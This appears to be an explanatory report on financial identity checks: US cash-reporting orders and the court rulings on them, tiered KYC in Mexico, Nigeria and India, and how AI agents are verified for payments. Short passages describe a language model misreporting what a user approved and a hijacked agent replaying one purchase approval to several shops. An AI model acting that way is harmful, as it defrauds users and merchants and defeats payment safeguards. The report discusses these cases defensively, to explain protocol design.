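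The fullest account is the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a case against the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. Novedades is a small San Diego shop, and many of its customers have low incomes and do not use banks. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, but now about 99 percent of its business required a report. The owner expected the reports, at 25 minutes each, to add 14 to 17 hours of paperwork a day in a shop that usually has one person on duty.

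The order applied to her for about a week before a judge suspended it. In that time, 50 to 60 percent of the customers she explained the rule to left without completing their transaction. They were afraid of being mistaken for criminals or put on a list of them. Some planned to use shops outside the listed postcodes, and at least one similar shop was five minutes' drive away. A competitor had already called one customer to invite him to switch.

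A second shop in San Diego reported losing the same share, and businesses in Texas described similar declines. All this evidence comes from owners who wanted the courts to block the order. Judge Kenneth Lee, who dissented, noted that the percentage covered only customers who had heard an explanation, so others may have filled in the form without asking for one. Some who left may have been newcomers, and regulars put off by a new rule often come back. He also objected that the owner had supplied no figures for revenue or costs, but the government's lawyers conceded that there was evidence of harm. The case gives good evidence that many people will walk out when a shop demands identification for a small sum, but weak evidence of how long they stay away, and nobody tracked where they went.

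Most of the customers the owner described stayed away because they were afraid of the record. She did not report that they lacked papers, and accepting more kinds of document would not have brought them back.

Courts have blocked the order several times. In *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found that it probably violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The judge saw no sense in exempting banks, PayPal and Venmo, and doubted that any cartel would launder millions of dollars in $200 amounts. The Treasury had answered that cartels split large sums into small ones to avoid reports, and that a $200 threshold would catch nearly all of these while leaving out trivial amounts. In October 2025, a judge in El Paso followed the same reasoning and protected the businesses named in another suit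 from the order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*.

In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the California injunction by two votes to one. It held that the Treasury had probably made a general rule without the public consultation the law requires, and had ignored what the rule would cost businesses. On 7 December a second appeal court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld a block on the order, according to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026). Both rulings are preliminary. The campaign group Papers, Please! (2026) complains that the courts in the California case considered the rights of the shops but never those of the customers whose details the Treasury would collect.

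Meanwhile the Treasury kept renewing the order in a milder form.

| In force from | Cash transactions to report | Area |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Over $200, up to $10,000 | 30 postcode areas in California and Texas |
| September 2025 | $1,000 to $10,000 | The same areas, more of Texas and two counties in Arizona |
| March 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Adds more of Arizona and parts of New Mexico |
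| September 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Parts of Texas and New Mexico only |

The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs until 1 March 2027 and exempts businesses that an injunction against the first order protects. It still forbids a shop to write "known customer" on the report instead of recording an identity document, so a shopkeeper can't vouch for someone she has served for ten years. In *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents the San Diego shop, connects the removal of California and Arizona from the order to the July ruling. The Treasury still argues that the reports give investigators leads on the cartels.

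The Treasury used the same power in Minnesota, home to the largest Somali community in the country. Early in 2026 it ordered banks and transfer firms in the two counties around Minneapolis and St Paul to report transfers abroad of $3,000 or more. Most family transfers are far smaller, so this order probably drove away fewer customers than a $200 threshold would have. In November the Treasury also withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for collecting identifying details on payments that cross the US border, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

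### What investigators lose

When the Treasury set out its procedure for such local orders in 1989, it wanted to keep them secret because criminals who learned of one would "move on to another non-targeted branch", as quoted by the Ninth Circuit. But in 2025 it published the order with the list of postcodes.

Suppose 1,000 people use a shop each month and five of them are laundering drug money. If 550 people leave when the shop starts asking for identification, the Treasury receives 450 detailed reports. The launderers have the strongest reason to leave, and if all five do, none of the reports will cover the people the rule was meant to catch. The other 545 who left are honest, and many will be harder to trace than before.

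When a remittance channel closes, how much harder its customers' money becomes to trace depends on where they go. If they drive to another licensed shop, tracing is only slightly harder, because that shop also keeps records and must report suspicious transactions. If a transfer firm loses its bank and sends cash by courier, it may still know its customers, but no bank monitors the flow of money for odd patterns. A customs declaration for $200,000 lists the courier and the total, but not the thousand families whose money is in the bag. If a person gives $200 to a neighbour flying home, there is no record.

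When a transfer firm runs its customers' money through a manager's personal bank account, the resulting records are worse for an investigator than an obvious gap. The bank has carefully verified the manager and its file looks complete, but hundreds of strangers' payments are recorded as hers. She resembles a straw principal, except that she and the people whose money she moves may all be honest.

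AI agents make this last arrangement easy. If Josefina's agent can't get an account, she can give $150 in cash to a friend who has a driver's licence and ask the friend's agent to send it. The bank will see a verified customer, a correctly bound agent and an authorised payment, but it will have no way to know that the money is Josefina's. If it had accepted her consular card, it would have had her name.

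## Whether tiered identity checks keep poor customers in

Regulators can use tiered KYC to let people without full identity papers open their own accounts instead of borrowing a friend's. Banks ask for little proof of identity on small, capped accounts and for more as the limits rise. The cap partly replaces documents, as it did for the marketplace that limited its losses to $25 a user. Mexico, Nigeria and India have all tried this, and all three found it easier to get people an account than to make the account useful to them.

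### Mexico's four levels

In August 2011 Mexico sorted bank deposit accounts into four levels. The caps and permitted uses in the table come from the Bank of Mexico's *Circular 14/2011*. The identity proof required comes from *The Use of Financial Inclusion Data Country Case Study Mexico*, by the Alliance for Financial Inclusion (AFI), a network of central banks and other financial regulators.

| Level | Proof required | Cap on monthly deposits | Permitted uses |
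|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, so the holder can be anonymous | About $291, with a balance of at most $388 | Card payments and cash withdrawals inside Mexico |
| 2 | Name, birth date, gender, address and home state, with no photocopies | About $1,165 | Cards, transfers, direct debits and phone banking |
| 3 | The same, plus details such as occupation, national identity number and tax number, with no photocopies | About $3,885 | The same as level 2 |
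| 4 | A visit in person and copies of documents | None | The same, plus cheques |

The dollar figures use 2013 exchange rates. The rule itself counts in investment units, a Mexican unit of account whose peso value follows inflation, so the caps keep pace with prices without anyone amending them. (AFI lists a level 2 cap of $583, which matches a smaller account that banks could offer only until February 2013.)

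Faz and Dias explain in *Bold Move Toward Simplifying AML/CFT* how the authorities chose the limits in an earlier version with five levels. The authorities set each monthly cap just above the average income of the households they wanted to reach, so that a family could deposit everything it earned. They limited deposits instead of withdrawals, so someone on level 2 could deposit $200 a month for a year and spend the whole $2,400 on a new roof. Banks had to monitor every account for suspicious patterns and freeze any suspect level 1 account until the holder identified herself.

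Level 1 came closest to serving a completely unidentified customer, but banks could not let holders spend from it through a phone or any other electronic device, so an AI agent could not have used it. That restriction mattered because the cap applied to each account, and a bank can't count the accounts of someone it hasn't identified. A launderer with 100 cards could have deposited $29,100 a month, but he would have had to carry the cards from one cash machine to the next.

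Banks opened 9.1 million accounts in the first two years, according to CGAP's *Mexico’s Tiered KYC*, a review by a financial-inclusion group based at the World Bank. Half were level 1, 23 percent were level 2 and 4 percent were level 3. The review doesn't account for the rest. Banks also converted 2.9 million existing prepaid cards into level 1 accounts.

Many of these people were not new customers. Level 1 consisted mostly of accounts for government benefits, which the state had previously paid onto prepaid cards. Level 2 is a better measure of what the reform added, because most of its accounts came from two new products. BBVA Bancomer sold a card account through convenience stores, and Banamex and the phone company Telcel let customers open an account on their phones. There were about 2.1 million Level 2 accounts in a country with 83 million people aged 15 or over.

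At the end of 2012, accounts linked to phones made up only about 1.1 percent of deposit accounts at commercial banks. AFI suggests this was partly because customers could mostly pay only people at the same bank. Shops acting as bank agents were supposed to bring the service closer, but 57 percent of them could open an account and only 25 percent paid out cash. Only 89 of the 672 municipalities with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants had an agent. In the others, a customer who met every identity requirement might still have had to travel to another town to withdraw money.

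More Mexicans have gained access to finance since then. INEGI, the national statistics institute, found that 56 percent of adults had at least one financial product in 2012. INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Inclusión Financiera (ENIF)* (2025) puts the 2024 figure at 72.8 percent of women and 80.9 percent of men. Those figures include loans, insurance and pension accounts, and over the same years digital banks arrived and social programmes grew, so the tiers account for only an unknown part of the rise. Use still lags behind access, with barely a third of Mexicans saving with a financial institution, according to El Cronista's *Hacienda lanza plan para aumentar el acceso de más mexicanos*.

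The authorities do not appear to have published how many account holders moved up a level, or how many accounts criminals abused. Two years in, CGAP was still hoping for figures on abuse. The FATF rated Mexico only partially compliant on customer checks in 2018, mainly over company owners, existing customers and one-off transactions. Mexico then barred simplified checks whenever a bank has a suspicion, according to FATF's *Mexico* (2021), and the FATF raised its rating.

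### Nigeria's three tiers

The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Three-Tiered Know Your Customer (KYC) Requirements* (2013) noted that many Nigerians had no formal identification and could not afford to get it. An earlier regulation had let clergy, village heads and headteachers vouch for such people. Tier 1 of the 2013 rules went further by asking for a passport photograph and basic details such as name, birth date and address, without requiring banks to verify any of them.

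In return, a Tier 1 customer could pay in at most 20,000 naira at a time, then about $130, and hold at most 200,000. Tier 2 raised those limits to 50,000 and 400,000 naira, but the bank had to check the customer's details against an official database such as the voters' register. Tier 3 had no limit on the balance but required full documents and a visit to a branch. Tiers 1 and 2 did not allow international transfers. A Nigerian with Josefina's problem would have got an account but could not have used it to send $150 to her mother abroad.

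Allowing banks to offer the accounts did not by itself get the accounts to customers. Eighteen months later, inspectors made spot checks at bank branches around the country. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Report on the Three-Tiered Know Your Customer (TKYC) Compliance Exercise* (2014) told banks to publicise the tiers, including in rural areas, to train staff in the policy and to send in quarterly figures. It did not state how many branches had failed to offer the accounts, and the quarterly figures do not seem to have led to a public series of accounts by tier.

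The caps also caused complaints. BusinessDay's *CBN seeks to expand banking net in new tiered KYC requirements* reports that in 2016 the central bank raised the tier 1 limits to 50,000 naira for a single deposit and 300,000 for the balance. Unlike Mexico's limits, Nigeria's are fixed amounts in naira, so inflation tightens them every year they aren't raised. At 12 percent inflation, a fixed cap loses half its value in about six years.

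Until December 2023, tier 1 differed from the other tiers because customers could open an account without a bank verification number, which banks issue after taking biometrics, or a national identification number. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular on Tier 1 Wallets and Accounts* (2023) then required every tier 1 customer to have one of the two. Banks had to immediately stop opening accounts without one and block existing accounts that lacked one, at once if the account was empty and from 1 March 2024 if it held money. From that date, a trader with 40,000 naira in a phone wallet and neither number would have been unable to withdraw it or receive another payment.

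There is a case for this change, because people can easily get around a cap by opening many accounts if no evidence is required. A single number is also easier to provide than a file of documents, and a bank can itself enrol a customer for the verification number. But the central bank gave no figures for abuse in its circular, and it doesn't seem to have published how many accounts banks blocked. It also told banks to stop enrolling a customer if her details did not match the database, so she could be refused over a misspelt name.

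The caps stayed, and the central bank told banks to enforce them strictly. Tier 1 customers now had to prove their identity, but they were still subject to limits that had compensated for the lack of that proof. To escape the limits entirely, they have to reach tier 3, which still requires a trip to a bank, as Abayomi-Olukunle points out in *Should In-Person or Banking Hall Verification Still Be Mandatory for Bank Accounts*. Someone who opened a wallet by phone because the nearest branch was 40 kilometres away would still have to travel to a bank.

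### India's small accounts and electronic checks

Since late 2010, people in India with no accepted identity document have been able to open the country's simplest account, the "small account", with a photograph and a signature or thumbprint made in front of a bank official. The Reserve Bank of India's rules limit deposits to 100,000 rupees a year, the balance to 50,000, and withdrawals and transfers to 10,000 a month. Someone whose employer paid in 9,000 rupees a month would exceed the yearly limit in the twelfth month. The account lasts for 12 months, and for another 12 if the holder shows that she has applied for an official document. It cannot receive money from abroad until she has fully proved her identity.

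Electronic KYC made full proof of identity cheaper, so fewer people needed the small account. From 2013 an applicant could give a bank her Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, and the authority that runs Aadhaar would send the bank her name, address, birth date and photograph. In 2014 the government launched Jan Dhan, a campaign to give every household a bank account with no minimum balance. Banks had opened more than 500 million of these accounts by August 2023.

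The World Bank's Global Findex survey found that the share of Indian adults with an account rose from 53 percent in 2014 to 80 percent in 2017. In 2017, 48 percent of account holders had not used their account in the past year, the highest share of any country. At the end of 2023, the government still classed about a fifth of Jan Dhan accounts as inoperative, meaning the customer had made no transaction for two years. These totals combine small accounts with fully verified ones, so they can't show how many people got an account because less proof was required, or how many later moved to a fully verified one.

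The clearest case of abuse also comes from India. In November 2016 the government cancelled the largest banknotes and gave people a few weeks to deposit them in a bank. Deposits in Jan Dhan accounts rose from about 456 billion rupees to 728 billion in two weeks. Some of that was the holders' own cash, but officials suspected that richer people were paying poor ones to deposit undeclared money for them. Verifying a villager's fingerprint does not stop her from acting as a straw principal and lending out her account. The Reserve Bank limited withdrawals from Jan Dhan accounts to 10,000 rupees a month, saying it wanted to protect farmers and villagers from money launderers. The limit applied to every holder, including those who had done nothing unusual.

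In 2017 India's government made Aadhaar compulsory for bank accounts and told banks to stop operating any account whose holder missed the deadline. Nigeria took a similar step six years later. The Supreme Court suspended the deadline and, in September 2018, struck down the rule. The majority found it disproportionate because it treated every resident as a suspect, and because blocking an account takes away a person's property. The judges also ended private companies' use of Aadhaar checks under contract, but let the state keep requiring Aadhaar for welfare. In 2019 Parliament allowed banks to use the electronic check again for customers who volunteer, and barred them from turning away people who prefer another form of identification.

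The ruling left the cheap check available but removed the penalty for failing it. Nigeria kept the penalty, so customers without an identity number lost accounts they already had.

### What trials exist

The Mexican, Nigerian and Indian figures all compare a country with its own past. No controlled trial of tiered KYC appears to exist, although two Indian states used lotteries to decide where to introduce fingerprint checks in welfare.

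Trials of free basic accounts are the closest evidence on whether tiered checks keep poor customers in. *Banking the Unbanked? Evidence from Three Countries* (Dupas, Karlan and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that offered such accounts to randomly chosen people in Uganda, Malawi and Chile. Over two years, 17 percent of those offered an account in Uganda, 10 percent in Malawi and 3 percent in Chile made at least five deposits, and the offer had no clear effect on overall savings. Most people made little use of the accounts, even though they were free and much easier to open.

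Making an account easier to use may do more. In *How Debit Cards Enable the Poor to Save More*, Bachas, Gertler and colleagues (2021) studied Mexican welfare recipients who already had savings accounts and received debit cards at different times. After two years with a card, they had built up savings worth about 2 percent of their annual income. The card let them withdraw money and check their balance without going to a branch, and they came to trust the bank. Neither study varied the identity check, so the evidence on tiers is indirect, but it suggests that the number of accounts opened is a poor measure of whether a tier worked.

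CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* argues that regulators may need to reconsider restrictive tiers that improve access but limit the quality of service, and therefore how much people use it. A tier that forbids transfers abroad or caps deposits below a month's wages can raise a country's inclusion figures while account holders keep using cash.

### The 2025 change to the international standard

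Until February 2025, the FATF's international standard permitted lighter checks but did not encourage them. Nigeria's central bank relied on that permission in 2013. The FATF then changed its first recommendation, which tells countries to match their controls to the risk. Countries now have to allow and encourage simplified measures where risks are lower. The FATF also replaced the word "commensurate" with "proportionate", which it defined as fitting the level of risk and effectively reducing it.

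Two smaller changes may matter as much. Supervisors must now take account of what a bank already does to reduce a risk, so that they don't push it into excessive checks. And opening an account remotely now counts as a sign of possible higher risk only if the bank lacks suitable precautions. Anyone who applies through an AI agent applies remotely, so the old wording always treated such applications as possibly higher risk.

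In June 2025 the FATF followed with guidance of more than 140 pages. It advises that if two measures would both control a risk, the less burdensome one is usually the better choice. It also widens the definition of financial inclusion from having an account to actively using suitable and affordable services, which answers part of CGAP's complaint. Its examples show different ways to sort customers:

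- Swedish banks and the migration agency set up an online process in which the agency confirms an asylum seeker's identity, so that she can open an account.
- Dutch banks agreed on how to treat dealings with countries on the EU's high-risk list, with separate steps for low, neutral and high-risk cases. A transfer to such a country does not automatically trigger the strictest checks.
- In Singapore, retail banks offer restricted accounts to people who pose a higher risk, such as those with convictions for serious financial crime. Banks monitor these accounts closely and must offer a review to anyone they reject.

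With the Singapore account, the bank knows exactly who the customer is and has good reason to worry about him, but a limited account is still safer for everyone than leaving him to deal in cash. A bank that accepts this reasoning for a convicted fraudster would struggle to justify refusing a capped account to a hotel cleaner with a consular card because of the risk.

Guidance isn't binding, and countries care more about the evaluations that decide whether they go on a list. *Does the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Help or Hinder Financial Inclusion*, a Center for Global Development review, examined 33 evaluations of developing countries from 2015 to 2018. Evaluators mostly supported simplified checks but were inconsistent about whether exclusion itself counts as a risk. The FATF revised its evaluation method in June 2025 to match the new recommendation, but it is too soon to know whether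 that has changed what banks do.

### Why banks don't offer accounts the law allows

A tier lowers the cost of checking a customer, which should make a bank more willing to serve her under the refusal rule. But the cap on her balance also lowers what the bank can earn. If the bank makes 4 percent a year on deposits, a Mexican level 1 account at its limit would bring in about $15.50 a year. One with an average balance of $40 would bring in $1.60, which may not cover the cost of the card.

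Banks also risk more by asking for too few documents than by asking for too many. Asking for too many loses the bank a customer worth a few dollars, but if it asks for too few and the customer turns out to be a criminal, a regulator may decide years later that the account never qualified for the lighter check. A cautious compliance department will therefore ask everyone for a passport, even when the law allows less.

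The FATF's rules for international payments allow lighter identity checks below $1,000 or €1,000. CGAP reports that large banks don't use this exemption, because the rule's design has led countries to apply it differently. A bank that can't be sure the next country accepts the lighter check will collect the full set of papers to be safe. Josefina's $150 is far below the threshold, but she still needs all the papers.

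Clear supervision helps reduce banks' fear of penalties. Nigeria's inspectors asked branches whether they were offering the low tiers, whereas inspectors more often ask whether a bank has been too lax. The new FATF duty on supervisors encourages the same approach, but neither measure makes an unprofitable account profitable.

A legal right to an account addresses refusals on commercial grounds. The European Union's 2014 directive on payment accounts entitles anyone legally resident in the EU to a basic account, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address. The bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days, and it must normally give its reason for refusing in writing. However, it must still refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering law, so it can turn down an applicant whose papers fail the check. Sweden's arrangement with its migration agency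 fills this gap by supplying proof of identity that the bank can accept. The United States has no equivalent right, and the European one generally doesn't cover people without legal residence.

Governments can also issue the accounts themselves. At Mexico's state-owned Banco del Bienestar, women hold more than 29 million accounts and men hold 11 million, according to El Cronista's *El efecto Azteca-Coppel*, though the newspaper doesn't give the accounts' level. Most Jan Dhan accounts are also at banks that the Indian government owns or controls. A public bank can keep customers who lose it money, because the state spends less on handing out cash. But its customers depend on the government's goodwill, which would worry anyone who fears that officials will search the bank's records.

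### Where tiers did better

The more popular accounts shared some features, though before-and-after comparisons can't show whether these made them succeed. Customers had a reason to use the accounts from the first day. In Mexico the reason was usually a benefit payment or, for Transfer Banamex, the ability to send money to a friend by phone. People could also open the accounts at a shop or on a phone with identity evidence they already had. According to CGAP's review of Mexico, simplified accounts have done better in countries that did not force banks to provide free transactions, presumably because those banks had some reason to sell them.

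The level of the cap also matters, as does keeping it up to date. Mexico tied its limits to household income and inflation. Nigeria had to raise its limits after complaints. India's yearly limit was too low for a modest full-time wage, and its expiry date gave people without documents two years to get some, which was probably too short for anyone who lacked a birth certificate.

Changing identity requirements after people have deposited money does particular harm. Nigeria could have applied its identity number rule only to new accounts, or let account holders without a number withdraw their money. A customer who has seen a neighbour's wallet blocked has a good reason to keep her own savings in cash.

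Low tiers have also restricted cross-border payments. Mexico's level 1 card did not work abroad, Nigeria's two lower tiers barred foreign transfers, and India's small account could not receive money from another country. Regulators' motive was understandable, since money that leaves the country is harder to trace and recover. But migrants need accounts mainly to send money home, and their families need them mainly to receive it. To help Josefina, a tier would have to allow small transfers to a named relative in Mexico, up to a monthly cap, and both banks would have to accept the lighter check.

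## How agents are checked today, and who is turned away

A tiered account lets a bank serve someone it knows little about, as long as the sums are small. By contrast, the companies that now decide which AI agents may enter websites and make payments mostly want to know which company runs the agent. They leave identifying the user to the bank that issued her card or to the company that supplies the AI model.

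### Signatures for known agents

A program that visits a website normally gives its name, but any program can give a false one. In May 2025 Cloudflare, which filters out unwanted traffic for many websites, proposed a stronger method called Web Bot Auth. The agent attaches a digital signature to each request, and Cloudflare checks it for the site. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare reads which key the agent used, fetches the matching public key from a directory and confirms that the signature fits. It rejects a signature that has expired (the one in their example lasts an hour) or that repeats a one-time code, so nobody can reuse a copied request.

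A valid signature doesn't show whether the signer can be trusted, so Cloudflare also keeps a list of bots and agents it recognises. Operators apply to join, and their agents must identify themselves honestly, keep their requests to a reasonable rate and follow each site's published instructions to bots. Cloudflare's policy, *Verified bots*, distinguishes bots that one company directs from "intermediaries", which carry out orders from many people. An agent that anyone can sign up for is an intermediary, and all its users share one signature, so a bookseller can tell that ChatGPT's agent is visiting but learns nothing about the customer.

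Cloudflare acknowledges that a site may trust an operator without trusting all of its users, and it is testing a way to pass on information about the person who instructed the agent. A site could then block a service's few dishonest users without blocking the honest ones. But the web header Cloudflare is testing usually carries an internet address, which shows roughly where the user is, so a site could also use it to refuse everyone from a particular country.

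### Paying through a card network

Visa and Mastercard built their agent schemes on the same signatures. Each keeps its own directory of registered agents, and the signature must show whether the agent is browsing or paying. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants how to recognise the agents Visa has approved. At the protocol's launch, Visa (2025) said an agent could send its intention to look or buy, whether the shop already knows the customer, and payment details. With the customer's consent, the agent can also share her email address, phone number or loyalty number, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025). The shop can then recognise a returning customer, but it still relies on Visa to decide which agents are legitimate.

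Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2025), explains in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that the company similarly registers and verifies each agent before it may pay. In March 2026 Mastercard added a way to record what the customer had allowed. Its draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), gives the example of someone who asks an agent to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. The record builds up in three layers.

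1. A credential provider, for example her bank, signs a credential that contains her email address, the last four digits of her card and a key held on her device. It lasts about a year.
2. She approves the limits, and her device signs them. This approval names the agent's own key and lasts between a day and 30 days.
3. The agent chooses the goods and signs one record for the card network and another for the shop. Both last about five minutes and contain a matching code, which proves that they concern the same order.

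Software can enforce the price limit and the choice of shop, but it treats descriptions such as colour and size only as information, so the customer could still get the wrong racket. Fourez (2026) emphasises in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that each party sees only the details it needs.

Google's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* concentrates on permission. The user approves one signed statement about what to buy and another about how to pay. The approval screen has to run on fixed code, because a language model might misreport what she agreed to. If she is present, she approves the final basket. If not, she approves limits, and the agent signs the order with its own key. The protocol can verify her signature or rely on a list of trusted agent companies, and it works with any payment method, so in principle she doesn't need a card.

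Google has given this protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, which has also received Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says Google's protocol defines what the user allowed and Mastercard's proves it. Both specifications leave others to decide who pays in a dispute.

In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and the Chinese-founded payments company Ant International said they had begun to align their rules. Their joint announcement, Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), proposes that each agent be linked to a validated "operator, cardholder, or business / organization". The companies also want shared certification requirements and continuous monitoring of transactions, but each network would still make its own decisions. Vaughn, in *Ant International,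 Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, points out that the plan came without specifications, governance or a timeline.

Read literally, the "or" in that announcement would let a validated operator stand behind an agent whose user the network has not identified. The networks have not said whether they intend this.

| Scheme | What it establishes about the software | What it establishes about the operator | What it establishes about the user |
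|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's list | A recognised bot or agent signed the request | Who runs it | Nothing yet, though Cloudflare is testing this |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approved the agent | Which registered party holds the key | Account or contact details, if she consents |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Mastercard registered the agent | Which registered party holds the key | That the cardholder approved these limits |
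| Google's payment protocol | Which key the agent used, if the user was absent | That it is on a trusted list, where the protocol uses one | That she approved the purchase or its limits |
| The September proposal | The agent met shared requirements | A validated operator, as one option | A validated cardholder or business, as another |

### The identity checks AI companies run

Some users must identify themselves to the company that supplies the AI model before their agent reaches any website. OpenAI has required identity documents since April 2025 from developers who want to use some advanced models, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news report. The report also describes software, introduced in January 2026, that estimates whether ChatGPT users are minors. Adults it wrongly flags may have to provide an ID or a live selfie to remove the resulting restrictions.

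The developer check has since spread to other OpenAI products and programmes. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original, unexpired government ID from a supported country, showing the holder's full name, birth date and photograph. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national ID cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. Accepting the last two helps migrants who have legal status but no valid passport. Each person may verify only one account or organisation, so a volunteer who builds agents for three refugee charities could verify one and would have to find someone else to verify each of the others.

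Anthropic brought in its own checks in July 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the checks would affect only a small group of people whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes wider uses, including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. Anthropic accepts government photo IDs from "most countries" but doesn't list them there. In August, Anthropic told applicants they could use a computer's camera, but by November the instructions mentioned only a phone.

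Both companies refuse photocopies and digital IDs. The EU's identity wallets would therefore fail both checks, even though governments stand behind them.

The companies differ more in how they treat people who fail. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form for contacting its staff. OpenAI does not let staff override a result or give further details of the decision, and offers retries or appeals only for some checks. At the rate of the best product in the US government's test, the software would refuse 105 of every 1,000 honest applicants. If 60 had taken a blurred photograph and 45 had a document the software can't read, a second attempt could be enough for the 60, but the other 45 would need a member of staff who can overrule the software.

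People whom OpenAI refuses keep the access they already have but can't use newer models and features. That is a much smaller loss than a closed bank account, though it may be decisive for a developer whose product depends on one of the newer models.

### The people who fall outside

People without a bank card cannot pay through Visa's or Mastercard's agent schemes, even if their agent behaves well. The networks don't ask shoppers for a passport, but the bank that issued the card probably asked for one or an equivalent. Honest people whom the banks wrongly refused therefore can't use the agent schemes either. Ant's wallet business might reach some of them if the three companies eventually recognise each other's agents and the wallet provider asks for less proof of identity than the banks do.

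People with unusual documents can't be sure they will be accepted. Josefina's expired passport would fail both AI companies' checks. Her consular card is a physical, government-issued photo ID, so it seems to meet Anthropic's written conditions. But neither company mentions consular cards in its instructions, and the software might not recognise one.

Some applicants have complained on OpenAI's forum about failed verification. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user asked for help after a mismatch over a document's language locked the verification, and a reply explained that support could not reset it or allow another attempt. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, an independent developer reported that the system confirmed the ID and selfie, then displayed a rejection. OpenAI's current rules are more permissive about retries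 than these replies were. The posts show that honest-seeming applicants got stuck, but not how many, because people who passed had no reason to write.

OpenAI lists the places where people may use its API and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used elsewhere. It also accepts identity documents only from supported countries, so a refugee could live in a listed country and still have their passport rejected. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum user asked whether a Russian passport would be accepted regardless of where its holder lived. Another complained that Persona, the firm running the checks, published little about which countries it covered.

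According to Fortune (2026), the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic in June 2026 from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including people living in the United States and the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the company's notice, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

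The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls that assess users' nationality. A passport would be the obvious proof, since an ordinary American driver's licence usually doesn't show citizenship. Such a check would exclude foreigners, as intended, and would also accidentally exclude citizens who have a licence but no passport.

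People who run their own agents may have no recognised operator to sign for them. Agent Community complains in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* that joining Cloudflare's list takes an application, compliance with its policy and a minimum volume of traffic, and that an agent drops off the list when its traffic goes quiet. An agent that serves 40 families at a community centre might never send enough requests. Cloudflare's current summary of its conditions mentions no minimum, so Cloudflare may have dropped it. Rejected applicants have to contact support to learn why.

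Agents that run at home aren't automatically barred. Lee's *The age of agents* reports that the first four agents Cloudflare admitted to its signed category included Goose, an open-source program that people can run on their own computers. In that category the signature comes from the platform or remote browser that the agent uses. Someone with a home-made agent could therefore send it through a recognised browser service, but she would then depend on that company's prices and rules. This also affects people whom an AI company has refused. They can download a model without showing ID, but the websites they want to use may not recognise the agent they build with it.

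Disabled people may lose most when a website mistakes an agent for a hostile bot. Visa acknowledged in its launch statement that bot detection can block legitimate agent transactions, and Flanagan lists help with navigating websites among the reasons a disabled person might use an agent. For example, a man who cannot use a mouse might ask an agent on his laptop to book a train, and the railway's filter might block it for completing the form in two seconds. Another customer could type the details again, but he can't. A signature from a recognised operator might get the booking through. Proof of his disability might too, but he would have to disclose a medical fact to buy a ticket.

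The companies' public records do not show how large any of these groups is. Cloudflare's directory lists the bots and agents it recognises and how much traffic they send, but not the applications it rejected. OpenAI lists common reasons for failed checks but does not say how often each occurs. Even if both companies published their refusals, the records would omit people who never apply because they lack a card or a suitable document.

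### How far the banking evidence carries over

A bank refuses people when checking them and covering their expected losses costs more than they bring in, and the same reasoning applies well to AI companies. Suppose an AI company earns $1 a year from a user on a free plan, and a staff member paid $40 an hour needs ten minutes to review her failed identity check. The review costs $6.67, which is more than the company earns from her in six years. A business customer who spends $500 a month would cover that cost within a day. A company that considers only profit will give the business a human reviewer and let the software's decision stand for the free user.

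Gatekeepers that vouch for others also have reason to drop an operator and all its users, as banks did when they closed transfer firms' accounts. Cloudflare can remove a service from its list if an attacker breaches the service's addresses or the operator leaves a security flaw unpatched. Either may be a good reason, but users who had nothing to do with the failure lose recognition too. Visa and Mastercard have a similar incentive to avoid operators whose agents generate too many disputes.

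A gatekeeper that faces a serious legal risk and cannot sort its users quickly may cut off all of them, as Anthropic did with two models after the June export order. The shutdown was wider than most banks' refusals but much shorter, and the company's older models remained available. Apart from that order, the penalties for serving the wrong customer are much less settled for agents than for banks, so banking studies are a poor guide to how many agent users will lose access. They are more useful for predicting which users gatekeepers will drop first.

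Unlike bank customers, agents can be copied for almost no money, so a cap that suits small bank accounts does little when a gatekeeper applies it to each agent.

Speed makes this worse. Suppose a customer approves a single purchase of up to $300, and a hijacked agent sends that approval to five shops in the same second. Each shop sees a valid approval, and the total could reach $1,500. Google's protocol forbids this, but a hijacked agent may ignore the rule. The card network or the payment credential's provider can catch the duplicates if it tracks approvals. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, has proposed that the parties share this information, as described in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

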